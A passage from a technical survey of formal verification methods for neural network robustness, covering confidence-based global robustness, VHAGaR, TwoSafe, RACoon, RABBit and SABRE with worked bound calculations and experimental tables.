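for n classes. To prove the property for a threshold κ, the verifier must prove it on the approximate network for κ minus this error. The soundness proof also needs the approximate confidence to be above 0.5.

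The error is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. The method can therefore use only thresholds above about 0.83 with five classes and none with ten, so Athavale and colleagues limit it to networks with two to five outputs.

The experiments used networks with up to 50 neurons and the same four datasets as Khedr and Shoukry. The German Credit network was robust above a confidence of 0.75 and had counterexamples below 0.7. On COMPAS, with ethnicity as the protected feature, Marabou found a counterexample for a confidence threshold of 0.99 in 26 seconds and took almost three hours to prove fairness above 0.999. The counterexample's true confidence was only 0.969, so these results don't settle whether the network is fair for thresholds between 0.969 and 0.999.

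The other robustness results look less impressive. Athavale and colleagues report that the networks for Adult and Law School are robust for confidence values above 0.5. Both networks have two classes, so the larger probability is never below 0.5, and a threshold of 0.5 exempts only exact ties. By the boundary argument, the answer of a network that is robust at this threshold cannot depend on any continuous feature. The Adult network was 77% accurate, compared with 84.55% for Khedr and Shoukry's, and always predicting the lower income class would give about 76%. The verifier may therefore have proved robustness for a network that gives almost everyone the same answer.

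Athavale and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the property, that a network with low confidence on every input satisfies it trivially. Dividing all the scores by the same large number leaves every predicted class unchanged but pushes the probabilities towards equality, until no input's confidence exceeds the threshold κ. A certificate therefore means little unless we also know the share of real inputs whose confidence exceeds κ.

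#### Finding the smallest sufficient margin

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure confidence by the margin between the predicted class's score and the next-highest score, so they don't have to approximate softmax. Their verifier, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest margin above which a given perturbation cannot change the predicted class, rather than checking a threshold fixed in advance.

A MILP solver cannot handle this task directly, because the condition must hold for all inputs. VHAGaR instead looks for the largest margin at which some input still has a successful perturbation. Each successful attack gives a lower bound on this margin, and the solver's relaxations give an upper bound. The user can stop the solver at any time and keep both bounds.

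The program contains two exact copies of the network, one for the original input and one for the perturbed input. VHAGaR shrinks it with constraints between the copies. Suppose the perturbation blackens one pixel. Neurons that do not depend on this pixel have equal values in both executions, so the copies can share their integer variables. The value of a first-layer neuron with a positive weight on the pixel can only decrease, so if the neuron is inactive in the original execution, it is also inactive in the perturbed one. This rules out one of the four combinations of active and inactive states.

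VHAGaR also runs an attack that searches for high-margin inputs and their perturbations together, and passes the results to the solver as a starting point. With a three-hour limit, the average gap between its lower and upper bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. The constraints and the attack together made VHAGaR 78.6 times as fast as the plain MILP. The networks had between 20 and 2,077 neurons, and the perturbations included shifts, rotations and changes in brightness.

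The resulting margin can be higher than necessary in practice, because Ω contains every possible image, including meaningless noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that nobody has a formal description of the meaningful images, so the verifier can't exclude the rest.

#### Requiring both inputs to be confident

In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), Athavale, Teuber and colleagues concluded that the 2024 definition was often too strict and could fail even for networks that seem secure. They proposed a symmetric version, which requires the same class only if both conf(x) and conf(x′) exceed κ. A network can satisfy this version even if an attacker can turn a confident correct answer into an unconfident wrong one. They consider this acceptable if, for example, people review the low-confidence answers.

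With two classes, we can calculate how much weaker the symmetric version is. Suppose a verifier has proved that the margin changes by at most 2 between any two inputs within ε of each other. Under the 2024 definition, an input is safe if its margin exceeds 2, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.88. To violate the symmetric version, the margin would have to go from above some value to below its negative, so a margin threshold of 1 is enough, which lowers the confidence threshold to 0.73.

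The team's tool, TwoSafe, computes its bounds with zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed vectors, each multiplied by any number from −1 to 1. TwoSafe keeps one zonotope for each execution and one for their difference. All three share the same multipliers, which preserves the link between the executions. At unstable ReLUs, TwoSafe adds multipliers to account for the approximation error. The method extends earlier work that compared two networks on the same input. The team checked the core of the method's soundness proof with the proof assistant Isabelle.

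Athavale and colleagues report that TwoSafe handles networks with 500 ReLUs in a layer or six layers of 50, and inputs with up to 561 features. They report that the 2024 method handles at most 15 ReLUs. The test networks include one that classifies particles at CERN and one that recognises human activities from wearable sensors.

#### Declining to answer near the boundary

A different approach builds the exemption into the classifier. Globally-robust networks have an additional output that means "no answer", and return it when the margin is too small to guarantee a stable class. They calculate the required margin from a Lipschitz constant, which is an upper limit on how fast the scores can change as the input changes. If the constant used is too low, the guarantee can be false. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*,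 showed that attackers could exploit unsound certificates from earlier implementations. Many of these implementations estimated the constant by power iteration, a standard numerical method whose result can be too low. The team wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved the code correct.

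## Choosing the bounds of all executions together

The I/O formulation fixes each execution's linear bounds before it links the executions, and RaVeN adds constraints between hidden neurons after the bounds are fixed. RACoon (Relational DNN Analyzer with Cross-Executional Bound Refinement), which Banerjee and Singh introduced in 2024, changes the bounds themselves. It still encloses each ReLU between lines for its own execution, but it chooses the slopes of those lines for all executions together, to seek the highest bound on the joint question. These slopes can differ from the ones that are best for each execution alone.

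### A slope that is best alone and worst together

Suppose that two executions share a shift δ between −1 and 1, and that their margins are

ReLU(δ) − 0.2  and  0.2 − 0.5δ.

The first margin is nonnegative for δ ≥ 0.2 and the second for δ ≤ 0.4. Every shift therefore leaves at least one input correctly classified, and a verifier should be able to prove it.

The second margin is already linear. For the first, the verifier bounds the ReLU from below by a line αδ, with a slope α between 0 and 1, which gives the bound αδ − 0.2. Separate tuning, as in α-CROWN, chooses the slope that maximizes the minimum of this bound. The minimum is −α − 0.2, at δ = −1, so it picks α = 0. The bound is then −0.2 for every δ, which is the true minimum of the first margin.

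This bound is the best possible for the first execution, but it makes the joint proof fail. At δ = 1, the bound on the first margin (−0.2) and the second margin (−0.3) are both negative. The linear program with a shared δ returns −0.2, the same value as the separate check.

With α = 1, the bound on the first margin becomes δ − 0.2. It reaches its minimum of −1.2 at δ = −1, but the second margin is 0.7 there, so the first does not matter. The two lines cross at δ = 4/15, where both equal 1/15. The linear program returns 1/15, which proves the property and is also the exact answer for the actual margins.

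| Slope α | Minimum of the first bound alone | Optimum of the linear program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.25 | −0.45 | −0.067 |
| 0.5 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 1 | −1.2 | 0.067 |

As the slope rises, the bound on the first execution steadily worsens while the joint bound improves. CROWN's fixed rule sets α = 1 here because the pre-activation ranges over [−1, 1], so the I/O formulation would succeed with untuned slopes and fail with separately tuned ones. Its success with untuned slopes would be luck, since the same rule gave the worst slope in the two-neuron network used to introduce linear relaxation.

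### One function to maximise

Banerjee and Singh replace the linear program with its Lagrangian dual, so a verifier can search for good slopes by maximising one function. Solving the linear program again for each candidate would be impractical because a network has thousands of slopes.

In their notation, the bound on the margin of execution i is Lᵢ·δ + aᵢ. The vector Lᵢ holds one coefficient per pixel, and the number aᵢ is the value of the bound at δ = 0. Both depend on the slopes αᵢ of that execution. (Earlier sections used aᵢ for the coefficients and bᵢ for the constant.) The program minimises t under the constraints Lᵢ·δ + aᵢ ≤ t and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

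The dual drops the constraints on t and adds a charge for violating them. Each constraint receives a weight λᵢ ≥ 0, and the objective becomes

t + Σᵢ λᵢ(Lᵢ·δ + aᵢ − t) = (1 − Σᵢ λᵢ)t + Σᵢ λᵢ(Lᵢ·δ + aᵢ).

Since t can be any number, the minimum of this expression is minus infinity unless the weights sum to 1. When they do, t cancels out, leaving a weighted average of the executions' bounds.

The minimum of this average over δ has a closed form. The average is linear in δ, and its coefficient for pixel j is Σᵢ λᵢLᵢ[j]. The worst δ moves each pixel by ε in whichever direction lowers the total, so the minimum is

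G = Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ − ε Σⱼ |Σᵢ λᵢLᵢ[j]|.

G accounts for the shared perturbation by taking the absolute value after summing over executions. A single-execution verifier instead subtracts ε Σⱼ |Lᵢ[j]| from each execution's constant. In G, if increasing a pixel lowers one margin and raises another, the pixel's coefficients have opposite signs and partly cancel. For the margins 0.5 − δ and 0.5 + δ from the earlier example, equal weights cancel the coefficients completely, and G is 0.5.

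The formula extends to limits on other norms of the perturbation δ. If the limit is on the p-norm of δ, the q-norm of the combined coefficients replaces the sum over pixels, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. When p = 2, q is also 2, so both norms are Euclidean.

RACoon maximises G over the weights and all the slopes by projected gradient ascent. Each step moves the parameters along the gradient of G, then projects them back so that every slope lies between 0 and 1 and the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. Without the closed form, each step of the maximisation would have to solve a minimisation over δ, which Banerjee and Singh consider hard to combine with gradient methods at this scale.

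In the ReLU example, L₁ = α, a₁ = −0.2, L₂ = −0.5 and a₂ = 0.2, so

G = −0.2λ₁ + 0.2λ₂ − |αλ₁ − 0.5λ₂|.

Starting from α = 0 and equal weights, G is −0.25. Raising α brings the first coefficient closer to cancelling the second, so G rises, whereas the objective of separate tuning, −α − 0.2, falls. At α = 0.5 the coefficients cancel and G reaches 0, which is enough for a proof. The maximum lies at α = 1 with weights (1/3, 2/3). The coefficient of δ is then 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, and

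G = −0.2/3 + 0.4/3 = 1/15.

### Why any slopes give a sound bound

Gradient ascent may stop before it reaches the highest point. G contains products of weights and slopes, so it is not concave in general, and the ascent can also settle on a local maximum. This can cost precision but can't produce a false proof. For any slopes between 0 and 1, any permitted weights and any allowed δ,

G ≤ Σᵢ λᵢ(Lᵢ·δ + aᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ λᵢ·marginᵢ(δ) ≤ maxᵢ marginᵢ(δ).

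The first inequality holds because G is the minimum of the weighted average over all δ. The second holds because each linear bound lies below its margin for every permitted slope, and the third because an average never exceeds the largest of its terms. If G is at least 0, then for every allowed δ at least one margin is nonnegative. This is true even if the slopes and weights are not optimal, so RACoon can stop after any step.

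Banerjee and Singh also prove that the joint optimum is never worse than the separate one. Separate tuning chooses each execution's slopes to maximize that execution's bound, aᵢ − ε Σⱼ |Lᵢ[j]|, and succeeds if the largest of the resulting bounds is nonnegative. The joint search can use the same slopes for the execution with the largest bound, giving it weight 1 and all other executions weight 0. G then equals that bound, so the maximum of G is at least as high.

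Duality gives a stronger comparison because, for fixed slopes, the maximum of G over the weights equals the optimum of the linear program. The joint optimum is therefore at least as high as the program's optimum with separately tuned slopes. Both comparisons hold for the true maximum of G, which a short run of gradient ascent may not reach.

The appendix adds a condition under which the joint optimum is strictly better. Let i be the execution with the best separate bound. Splitting the weight equally between i and another execution j improves on that bound if

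2‖Lᵢ‖₁ − ‖Lᵢ + Lⱼ‖₁ > (aᵢ − aⱼ)/ε.

This is true, for instance, when the two constants are equal and the coefficients are opposite and not all zero. Banerjee and Singh note that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the ReLU example, the condition fails with the separately tuned slope, since the left side is −0.5 and the right side is −0.4, but joint tuning still raises the bound from −0.2 to 1/15. This gain depends on a change of slope, and the condition tests only a change of weights.

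### What joint slopes cannot recover

Banerjee and Singh describe RACoon as using the dependencies between executions at all layers, but it uses them only to choose slopes. Each neuron's range still covers every value it could take if its execution were considered alone, and no constraint rules out pairs of hidden values that can't occur under the same perturbation.

On the network that illustrated RaVeN, the best value of G over all slopes and weights is −1.564, so RACoon cannot prove the property however long it runs. RaVeN reached the same value without its difference constraints, because with a single hidden layer the best joint slopes are equivalent to placing the full triangle around every ReLU.

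Later in 2024, Suresh, Banerjee and Singh wrote in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit* that RACoon scales better than RaVeN while maintaining its precision. The example shows that RACoon cannot match RaVeN's precision on every property. But RACoon is practical for batches of 20 or 50 images, because it skips the pairwise difference analysis and needs no solver variables for hidden neurons.

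### Several rival classes

So far each execution has had a single margin. With m rival classes per input, a set of n inputs again has mⁿ combinations of rivals to rule out, and each combination has its own function G to maximise. Four images with nine rivals each would need 6,561 separate optimisations.

RACoon tunes the slopes for only one combination. For each execution, it picks the rival class whose margin has the lowest initial bound, since the network is most likely to confuse the input with that class. It then uses the tuned slopes to bound all the margins of that execution. These bounds are valid because every slope between 0 and 1 is valid for every margin, but they may be loose for rivals not used in the tuning. This can make the result less precise when an attacker could plausibly get the same image misclassified as any of several classes.

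### The full algorithm

For a batch of k inputs, RACoon first runs an existing single-execution verifier on each input and stores the resulting linear bounds. It then drops every execution that the verifier proves robust.

It cannot tune the slopes for every subset of the remaining executions, since 20 executions have 1,048,575 nonempty subsets. Two limits keep the number small. RACoon ranks the executions by their lowest margin bound and keeps the k₀ executions whose bounds are closest to zero. It then runs joint refinement on every subset of these with at most k₁ members. For k₀ = 6 and k₁ = 4, the values in the experiments, this gives

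6 + 15 + 20 + 15 = 56 subsets.

The refinement runs 20 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient ascent, on each subset. Each step requires roughly as much computation as one single-execution analysis per member of the subset. The 56 subsets have 156 members in total, so the whole refinement is equivalent to about 3,120 such analyses, which run on a graphics processor.

The ranking favours executions that are nearly verified but does not account for which perturbations threaten them. If two executions are vulnerable to the same perturbations, their coefficients have the same signs and a joint bound gains little, even if both are nearly verified. A pair with larger violations and coefficients of opposite signs could be more useful, but the ranking may leave it out.

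Finally, RACoon passes all the bounds to the MILP that counts correctly classified inputs. An execution among the chosen six belongs to 26 of the 56 subsets, so each of its margins can have up to 26 refined bounds as well as the original one. At each δ, the highest bound is the tightest, so using them together can remove the relaxation error altogether. In the ReLU example, the slopes 0 and 1 give the bounds −0.2 and δ − 0.2, and the higher of the two always equals ReLU(δ) − 0.2.

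The program keeps the original bounds, so it contains every constraint of the I/O formulation. As long as the solver finishes, the program's certified accuracy can't be lower than the I/O formulation's, even if the gradient ascent works poorly.

Because k₀ doesn't grow with the batch, refinement may cover only a small part of a large batch. On an MNIST network with ordinary training, RACoon certified 6 points more than the I/O formulation for batches of 20, 3 points more for batches of 30 and 1 point more for batches of 50. On a network trained with COLT, a method that combines adversarial training with provable bounds, the gain hardly shrank, from 16.5 points for batches of 20 to 15.8 for batches of 50. Refining six executions, the most the stated setting allows, can raise the count by at most six, or 12 points in a batch of 50, so the experiment that gained 15.8 points probably refined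 more.

### Two executions on trained networks

Banerjee and Singh compared joint and separate tuning on pairs of randomly chosen images. They used four ConvSmall networks, each with four layers, some of them convolutional, and about 80,000 parameters. For each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, one network had been trained adversarially and the other with DiffAI, a method that optimises provable bounds. The perturbation limits were 0.1 and 0.12 for the MNIST networks, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 2/255 and 6/255 for the CIFAR-10 networks.

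The joint bound was higher than the separate bound at every step of the optimisation. In all four cases, the separate bound stayed negative but the joint bound rose above zero, which proved that no allowed perturbation makes the network misclassify both images.

Banerjee and Singh also gave the separately tuned bounds to the linear program with a shared δ. The result was still negative in all four cases, although it improved from −0.2 to −0.05 on the DiffAI network for MNIST. Linking the executions after tuning therefore recovered some of the lost precision, but the proof needed slopes chosen for the joint problem, as in the ReLU example. The test used only one pair of images per network, so it shows that such cases occur in trained networks but gives little evidence of how common they are.

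### Which parts of the method help

The appendix reports separate results for the parts of RACoon on 14 networks, using ten random batches per network. Each batch contained 20 images for MNIST or 10 for CIFAR-10. The table shows certified UAP accuracy in per cent for seven of the networks. IBPSmall and IBPMedium are networks trained on interval bounds.

| Network | I/O formulation | Separate tuning and MILP | Joint tuning, no MILP | RACoon |
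|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST ConvSmall, ordinary | 48.0 | 50.5 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
| MNIST ConvSmall, COLT | 69.0 | 72.5 | 81.5 | 85.5 |
| MNIST IBPMedium | 82.0 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, ordinary | 55.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10 IBPSmall | 17.0 | 29.0 | 36.0 | 39.0 |
| CIFAR-10 IBPMedium | 50.0 | 63.0 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig, DiffAI | 20.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

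Averaged over all 14 networks, RACoon certified 10.1 points more than the I/O formulation. Tuning the slopes separately, which α-CROWN could do in 2020, and then solving the MILP accounted for 5.4 of these points. Joint tuning added the other 4.7. The gain from joint tuning varied widely between networks, with 13 points on the MNIST network trained with COLT and none on ConvBig for CIFAR-10. The smaller differences reflect only a few images, since two points on CIFAR-10 correspond to two images out of 100.

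Joint tuning without the MILP did at least as well as separate tuning with it on every network. Joint tuning can prove that no perturbation causes every input in a subset to be misclassified, which guarantees at least one correct classification, and these guarantees can be added across subsets that share no inputs. The MILP can also combine information from overlapping subsets, and adding it raised the certified accuracy by another 1.5 points on average. It took up much of the running time on some networks. For the CIFAR-10 ConvSmall network with ordinary training, joint tuning alone took 3.0 seconds per batch and the full method took 7.2.

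Banerjee and Singh also varied k₀ and k₁ on four MNIST networks. The results below show certified accuracy in per cent and running time in seconds for two ConvSmall networks with ε = 0.1.

| k₀ | k₁ | Subsets | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 26.5 (1.4 s) | 54.5 (1.0 s) |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 31.5 (2.4 s) | 58.0 (1.7 s) |
| 6 | 2 | 21 | 33.0 (3.7 s) | 60.5 (2.8 s) |
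| 6 | 4 | 56 | 33.0 (6.1 s) | 61.5 (6.7 s) |
| 7 | 2 | 28 | 34.5 (5.1 s) | 61.0 (4.3 s) |
| 7 | 4 | 98 | 34.5 (8.2 s) | 62.0 (8.4 s) |

Including more executions helped much more than forming larger subsets. With six executions, going from pairs to subsets of up to four added nothing on the first network and one point on the second, and it roughly doubled the running time. On the first network, pairs from seven executions gave a better result in less time than the setting used in the main experiments. Larger subsets probably helped little because the MILP applies the bounds from all pairs at the same δ, so it can combine pairwise results into statements about larger groups without separate slopes for each group.

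## Splitting the problem into cases

RaVeN and RACoon bound the executions only once. If those bounds don't prove the property, they return "unknown", even when the property is true. Branch and bound instead splits the problem into cases, bounds each case, and splits the unproved cases again. It is the standard way to refine bounds for one execution. RABBit (2024) adapted it to relational verification for shared perturbations, and SABRE (2026) did so for global robustness.

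### Branch and bound for one execution

A verifier for ReLU networks usually splits on the sign of one unstable neuron's pre-activation. The neuron is active in one case and inactive in the other, so the ReLU is linear in both and needs no relaxation. Repeated splits form a search tree, as *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) describes. The search ends with a proof when the lower bound on the margin is positive in every open case, or with a counterexample when some input has a negative margin, according to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022). Splitting the input region also works but is inefficient when the input has many dimensions.

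The two-neuron network from the background section shows what one split can do. Its margin is

ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁) + 0.6,

with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The true minimum is 0.1, but the best bound from linear relaxation is −0.15. Suppose the verifier splits on the second neuron's pre-activation, x₁.

- If x₁ ≤ 0, the second ReLU is 0 and the first is at least 0, so the margin is at least 0.6.
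- If x₁ ≥ 0, the second ReLU equals x₁. With a slope of 0.5 for the first ReLU's lower line, the margin is at least 0.5(2x₁ + x₂) − x₁ + 0.6 = 0.5x₂ + 0.6, which is at least 0.1.

Both bounds are positive, so one split completes the proof and even recovers the exact minimum.

Splitting on the first neuron, z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂, would have been a worse choice. In the case z₁ ≥ 0, the bound is still −0.15, and recomputing the second neuron's range for this case raises the bound only to −0.07, so the verifier would have to split again.

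This case also shows how a fast verifier uses the condition z₁ ≥ 0. The relaxation gives the lower bound 1.5x₁ + x₂ + 0.1, whose minimum over the box is −2.4. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which extends α-CROWN with branching, adds a term βz₁ with β ≤ 0. Because z₁ is nonnegative in this case, the term can only lower the expression, so the bound stays valid. With β = −0.75 the expression becomes 0.25x₂ + 0.1, and its minimum over the box rises to −0.15. The verifier can tune β along with the slopes by gradient steps, without calling an LP solver.

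The order of the splits matters because the number of cases can double with each split. Trying every neuron would require bounding two new cases for each candidate, so verifiers estimate the benefit instead. BaBSR, a heuristic from 2020, scores each neuron by how much its relaxation lowers the current bound. In the example, the upper line for the second ReLU is x₁/2 + 1/2, and its constant lowers the bound on the margin by 0.5. The lower line for the first ReLU passes through the origin and does not lower the bound. BaBSR would therefore choose the second neuron, which is the right choice here. In a network with biases, it also estimates how the split changes their contribution.

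Splitting a neuron can also help indirectly, because a tighter range in one layer tightens the relaxations in later layers. Henriksen and Lomuscio's *DEEPSPLIT* uses this indirect effect to choose which neurons to split.

For one execution, case splitting is complete, because fixing the sign of every unstable neuron leaves a linear function that an LP can minimise exactly. There may be too many cases to check, so in practice the method succeeds only when most branches are settled before all their unstable neurons have been fixed.

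### What completeness requires for several executions

Running a complete verifier on each input separately still leaves the gap described earlier, as Suresh and colleagues note. More splitting does not help, because each execution's answer is already exact. The verifier has to account for how the executions are related when it bounds the cases.

A verifier that splits on the neurons of all executions together, and bounds each case with an LP containing a single shared δ, would in principle be complete for the k-UAP problem. Once every neuron's sign is fixed, all the margins are linear functions of δ, so the LP from the I/O formulation is exact for each choice of rival classes. However, the verifier might have to examine every combination of cases across the executions, which is the same obstacle that rules out the exact MILP.

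### Strong bounding: splitting all executions together

RABBit contains two branch-and-bound procedures. The first, strong bounding, tries to prove that no single perturbation is adversarial for every input in a chosen subset. It builds a product network with one copy of the network per input, scores the unstable ReLUs of all copies with a heuristic such as BaBSR, and splits on the highest-scoring ones.

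To bound each case, it maximises the joint function G that Banerjee and Singh introduced for RACoon, with the variables β added for the splits:

G = Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ(αᵢ, βᵢ) − ε‖Σᵢ λᵢLᵢ(αᵢ, βᵢ)‖₁.

Here Lᵢ and aᵢ are again the coefficients and the constant of the linear bound for execution i, and the weights λᵢ are nonnegative and sum to 1. Strong bounding uses both the signs fixed by a split, which RACoon's refinement cannot use, and the relation between executions, which α,β-CROWN cannot use.

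Splitting helps on the network that RACoon could not handle. The network computes p = ReLU(i₁ − i₂) and q = ReLU(−2i₁ + i₂), and the same shift (d₁, d₂), of up to 6 per coordinate, is added to the inputs (14, 11) and (11, 14). The margins are 2(p₁ − q₁) and 2(q₂ − p₂), where the subscripts on p and q indicate the execution. Without splitting, the best value of G is −1.564.

Now split on the pre-activation of p in the second execution, which is d₁ − d₂ − 3. If it is at most 0, then p₂ = 0 and the second margin is 2q₂, which is at least 0. If it is at least 0, then p₂ = d₁ − d₂ − 3. The lower lines give p₁ ≥ d₁ − d₂ + 3 and q₂ ≥ 0, and q₁ is at most 1. With equal weights, the average of the two margins is

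p₁ − q₁ + q₂ − p₂ ≥ (d₁ − d₂ + 3) − 1 + 0 − (d₁ − d₂ − 3) = 5.

G is 0 in the first case and 5 in the second, so for every shift at least one margin is nonnegative. One split therefore proves the same property that RaVeN proved with constraints on the differences between hidden neurons. The proof needs both the split, which makes p₂ linear, and the shared shift, which cancels when the verifier averages the margins.

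Suresh and colleagues prove that if the optimum of G is at least 0 in every case, no allowed perturbation makes the network misclassify every input in the subset. As in RACoon, gradient ascent is not guaranteed to find the optimum.

Strong bounding needs many more subproblems as the subset grows, because it combines every case for one execution with every case for the others. If a verifier can solve 729 subproblems in the time available and divides its splits evenly among three executions, it can split each execution into only 9 cases. Splitting the executions separately would allow 243 cases for each. Strong bounding also loses information, because each subproblem has its own linear bounds, too many to pass to the MILP that counts correctly classified inputs. The MILP receives only the fact that the subset has no common perturbation.

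### Strong branching: one execution at a time

The second procedure, strong branching, splits each execution separately and keeps the number of linear bounds fixed. It starts from bounds that RACoon has tuned jointly, and branching raises their constants without changing their coefficients.

Let T be the vector of fixed coefficients, called the target. The best constant is the minimum of margin(x) − T·x over the input box. Branch and bound computes a lower bound on this minimum. In each case the relaxation gives some linear bound L·x + b on the margin, and the smallest difference from the target has a closed form:

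b + (L − T)·x₀ − ε‖L − T‖₁,

where x₀ is the image at the centre of the box. RABBit maximises this expression over the slopes and β in every case. The lowest result over all cases becomes the new constant.

In the two-neuron network, the best linear bound before splitting was 0.25x₂ + 0.1, which has a minimum of −0.15. We use its coefficients, (0, 0.25), as the target. Splitting on the sign of x₁ gives L = (0, 0) and b = 0.6 in the first case and L = (0, 0.5) and b = 0.6 in the second. Both cases yield a constant of 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. The new bound, 0.25x₂ + 0.35, is 0.25 higher than the old one, and its minimum of 0.1 equals the true minimum of the margin.

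The relation between the executions affects branching only through the choice of target. RACoon picks slopes so that the bounds for some executions can compensate for weak bounds on others, and strong branching then raises the resulting bounds as much as it can. Strong branching cannot change the slopes if a different direction is better after branching.

### How RABBit combines the two

For a batch of k inputs, RABBit proceeds as follows:

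1. It runs RACoon, which supplies the jointly tuned bounds, and drops every input that passes a single-execution check.
2. It selects up to kₜ of the remaining inputs, preferring those closest to being verified, and applies strong branching to them. The targets come from the subsets with the highest joint bounds.
3. It applies strong bounding to subsets of the selected inputs, again in order of their joint bounds, until time runs out.
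4. Whenever either procedure produces something new, it solves the MILP again and keeps the highest certified accuracy so far.

As in the I/O formulation, the MILP has a 0-or-1 variable for each unverified input, here called zᵢ, which is 1 if the input counts as correctly classified. Each subset S that strong bounding has verified adds the constraint

Σ zᵢ ≥ 1, summed over the inputs in S.

Together, these constraints can guarantee more correct answers than they do separately. If RABBit has shown that no two of three inputs share an adversarial perturbation, the three constraints require at least two of the three variables to be 1, which guarantees at least two correct answers. Counting only disjoint subsets would guarantee just one.

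Suresh and colleagues describe RABBit as sound but incomplete, and their two theorems on the bounding steps establish soundness. RABBit is incomplete partly because its search is limited. In the experiments, kₜ was 10 for CIFAR-10 and 24 for MNIST, so many inputs in a batch of 50 may receive no refinement beyond RACoon's. Even 24 inputs have 16,777,215 nonempty subsets, far more than RABBit can process within the limit of k minutes for a batch of k inputs.

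### What each half of RABBit contributes

The ablation tests strong bounding and strong branching separately on nine networks. The table shows the average certified UAP accuracy in per cent over ten batches of 50 correctly classified images. SABR is a training method that optimises bounds on small boxes, and CITRUS is Xu and Singh's method for training against universal perturbations.

| Network and training | ε | Strong bounding | Strong branching | RABBit |
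|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, ordinary | 1/255 | 63.8 | 63.2 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, DiffAI | 5/255 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.8 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, SABR | 2/255 | 83.0 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall, CITRUS | 2/255 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 83.6 |
| CIFAR-10 ConvBig, DiffAI | 2/255 | 62.8 | 62.6 | 63.0 |
| MNIST ConvSmall, ordinary | 0.07 | 84.2 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| MNIST ConvSmall, DiffAI | 0.13 | 79.0 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
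| MNIST ConvSmall, SABR | 0.15 | 62.6 | 62.2 | 63.4 |
| MNIST ConvSmall, CITRUS | 0.15 | 74.0 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

The two procedures' results differ by at most 0.8 points, with strong bounding ahead on five networks and strong branching on two. Using both adds 0.2 to 1.6 points to the better result. Each row covers 500 images, so 0.2 points is one image. Either procedure alone therefore provides most of the benefit, and a simpler verifier with only one would lose little on these networks.

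Splitting also raises the joint bound itself. On 30 randomly chosen executions, strong bounding improved the bound over RACoon's by an average of 108.7% on the CIFAR-10 network trained with DiffAI and 77.9% on the one trained with CITRUS. The improvements on the corresponding MNIST networks were 57.7% and 40.8%. If the percentages are relative to the size of a negative starting bound, only an improvement above 100% makes the bound positive. That would help explain why large improvements in the bound can lead to modest gains in certified accuracy.

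### SABRE: splitting on the sign of a difference

RABBit splits on the sign of a neuron's pre-activation in one execution, while SABRE, by Fukuda and colleagues, splits on the sign of the difference between a neuron's pre-activations in two executions. SABRE targets global robustness, which limits how much a score can change between any two nearby inputs in a domain Ω.

As before, let Δ be the difference between the two pre-activations, with a range [L, U] that includes zero, and let D be the difference between the two ReLU outputs. Since D always lies between 0 and Δ, every pair (Δ, D) lies in one of two triangles that meet at the origin. The linear relaxation used by ITNE and RaVeN has to cover both triangles with one convex region, the quadrilateral with corners (L, L), (L, 0), (U, U) and (U, 0).

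Splitting at Δ = 0 lets the verifier use each triangle separately. The quadrilateral has area (U − L)²/2, and the triangles together have area (U² + L²)/2, so the split removes an area of |L|·U. For the range [−9, 6] from the earlier example, the area falls from 112.5 to 58.5. The split narrows the range of D most at Δ = 0, where the triangles allow only D = 0.

The network that Wang and colleagues used to illustrate ITNE shows how this tightens an output bound. It has p = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂) and q = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + x₂), and its output is ReLU(p − q). Each input coordinate may change by up to 0.1. Write Δ₁ and Δ₂ for these changes and D_p and D_q for the changes in p and q. The pre-activation differences both lie in [−0.15, 0.15], so the relaxation gives

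D_p − D_q ≤ 0.75Δ₁ − 0.25Δ₂ + 0.15 ≤ 0.25.

Now split on the sign of the pre-activation difference for p. If it is at least 0, D_p is at most Δ₁ + 0.5Δ₂, and

D_p − D_q ≤ 1.25Δ₁ + 0.075 ≤ 0.2.

If it is at most 0, D_p is at most 0 and D_p − D_q is at most 0.15. The overall limit is therefore 0.2. The final ReLU cannot enlarge a change, so the output also changes by at most 0.2, which is the true maximum.

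Fukuda and colleagues compare the two kinds of split on a tiny example network. Splitting on an individual neuron gives an output difference in [−0.15, 0.15], and splitting on a difference gives [−0.067, 0.15]. The second range can cover only one of the two cases if both inputs have the same domain, as the definition requires. Swapping the inputs reverses the sign of every difference, so the other case has the range [−0.15, 0.067]. Together the two cases span [−0.15, 0.15], so one split on a difference does not prove a smaller limit on the change, although later splits start from narrower ranges.

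### Why the method remains incomplete

After the split, each triangle is the smallest convex region that contains every possible pair of differences with that sign, but D can still be anywhere between 0 and Δ. D equals Δ if the neuron is active in both executions and 0 if it is inactive in both, and the sign of Δ does not determine which case applies.

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show the consequence. Let

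y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

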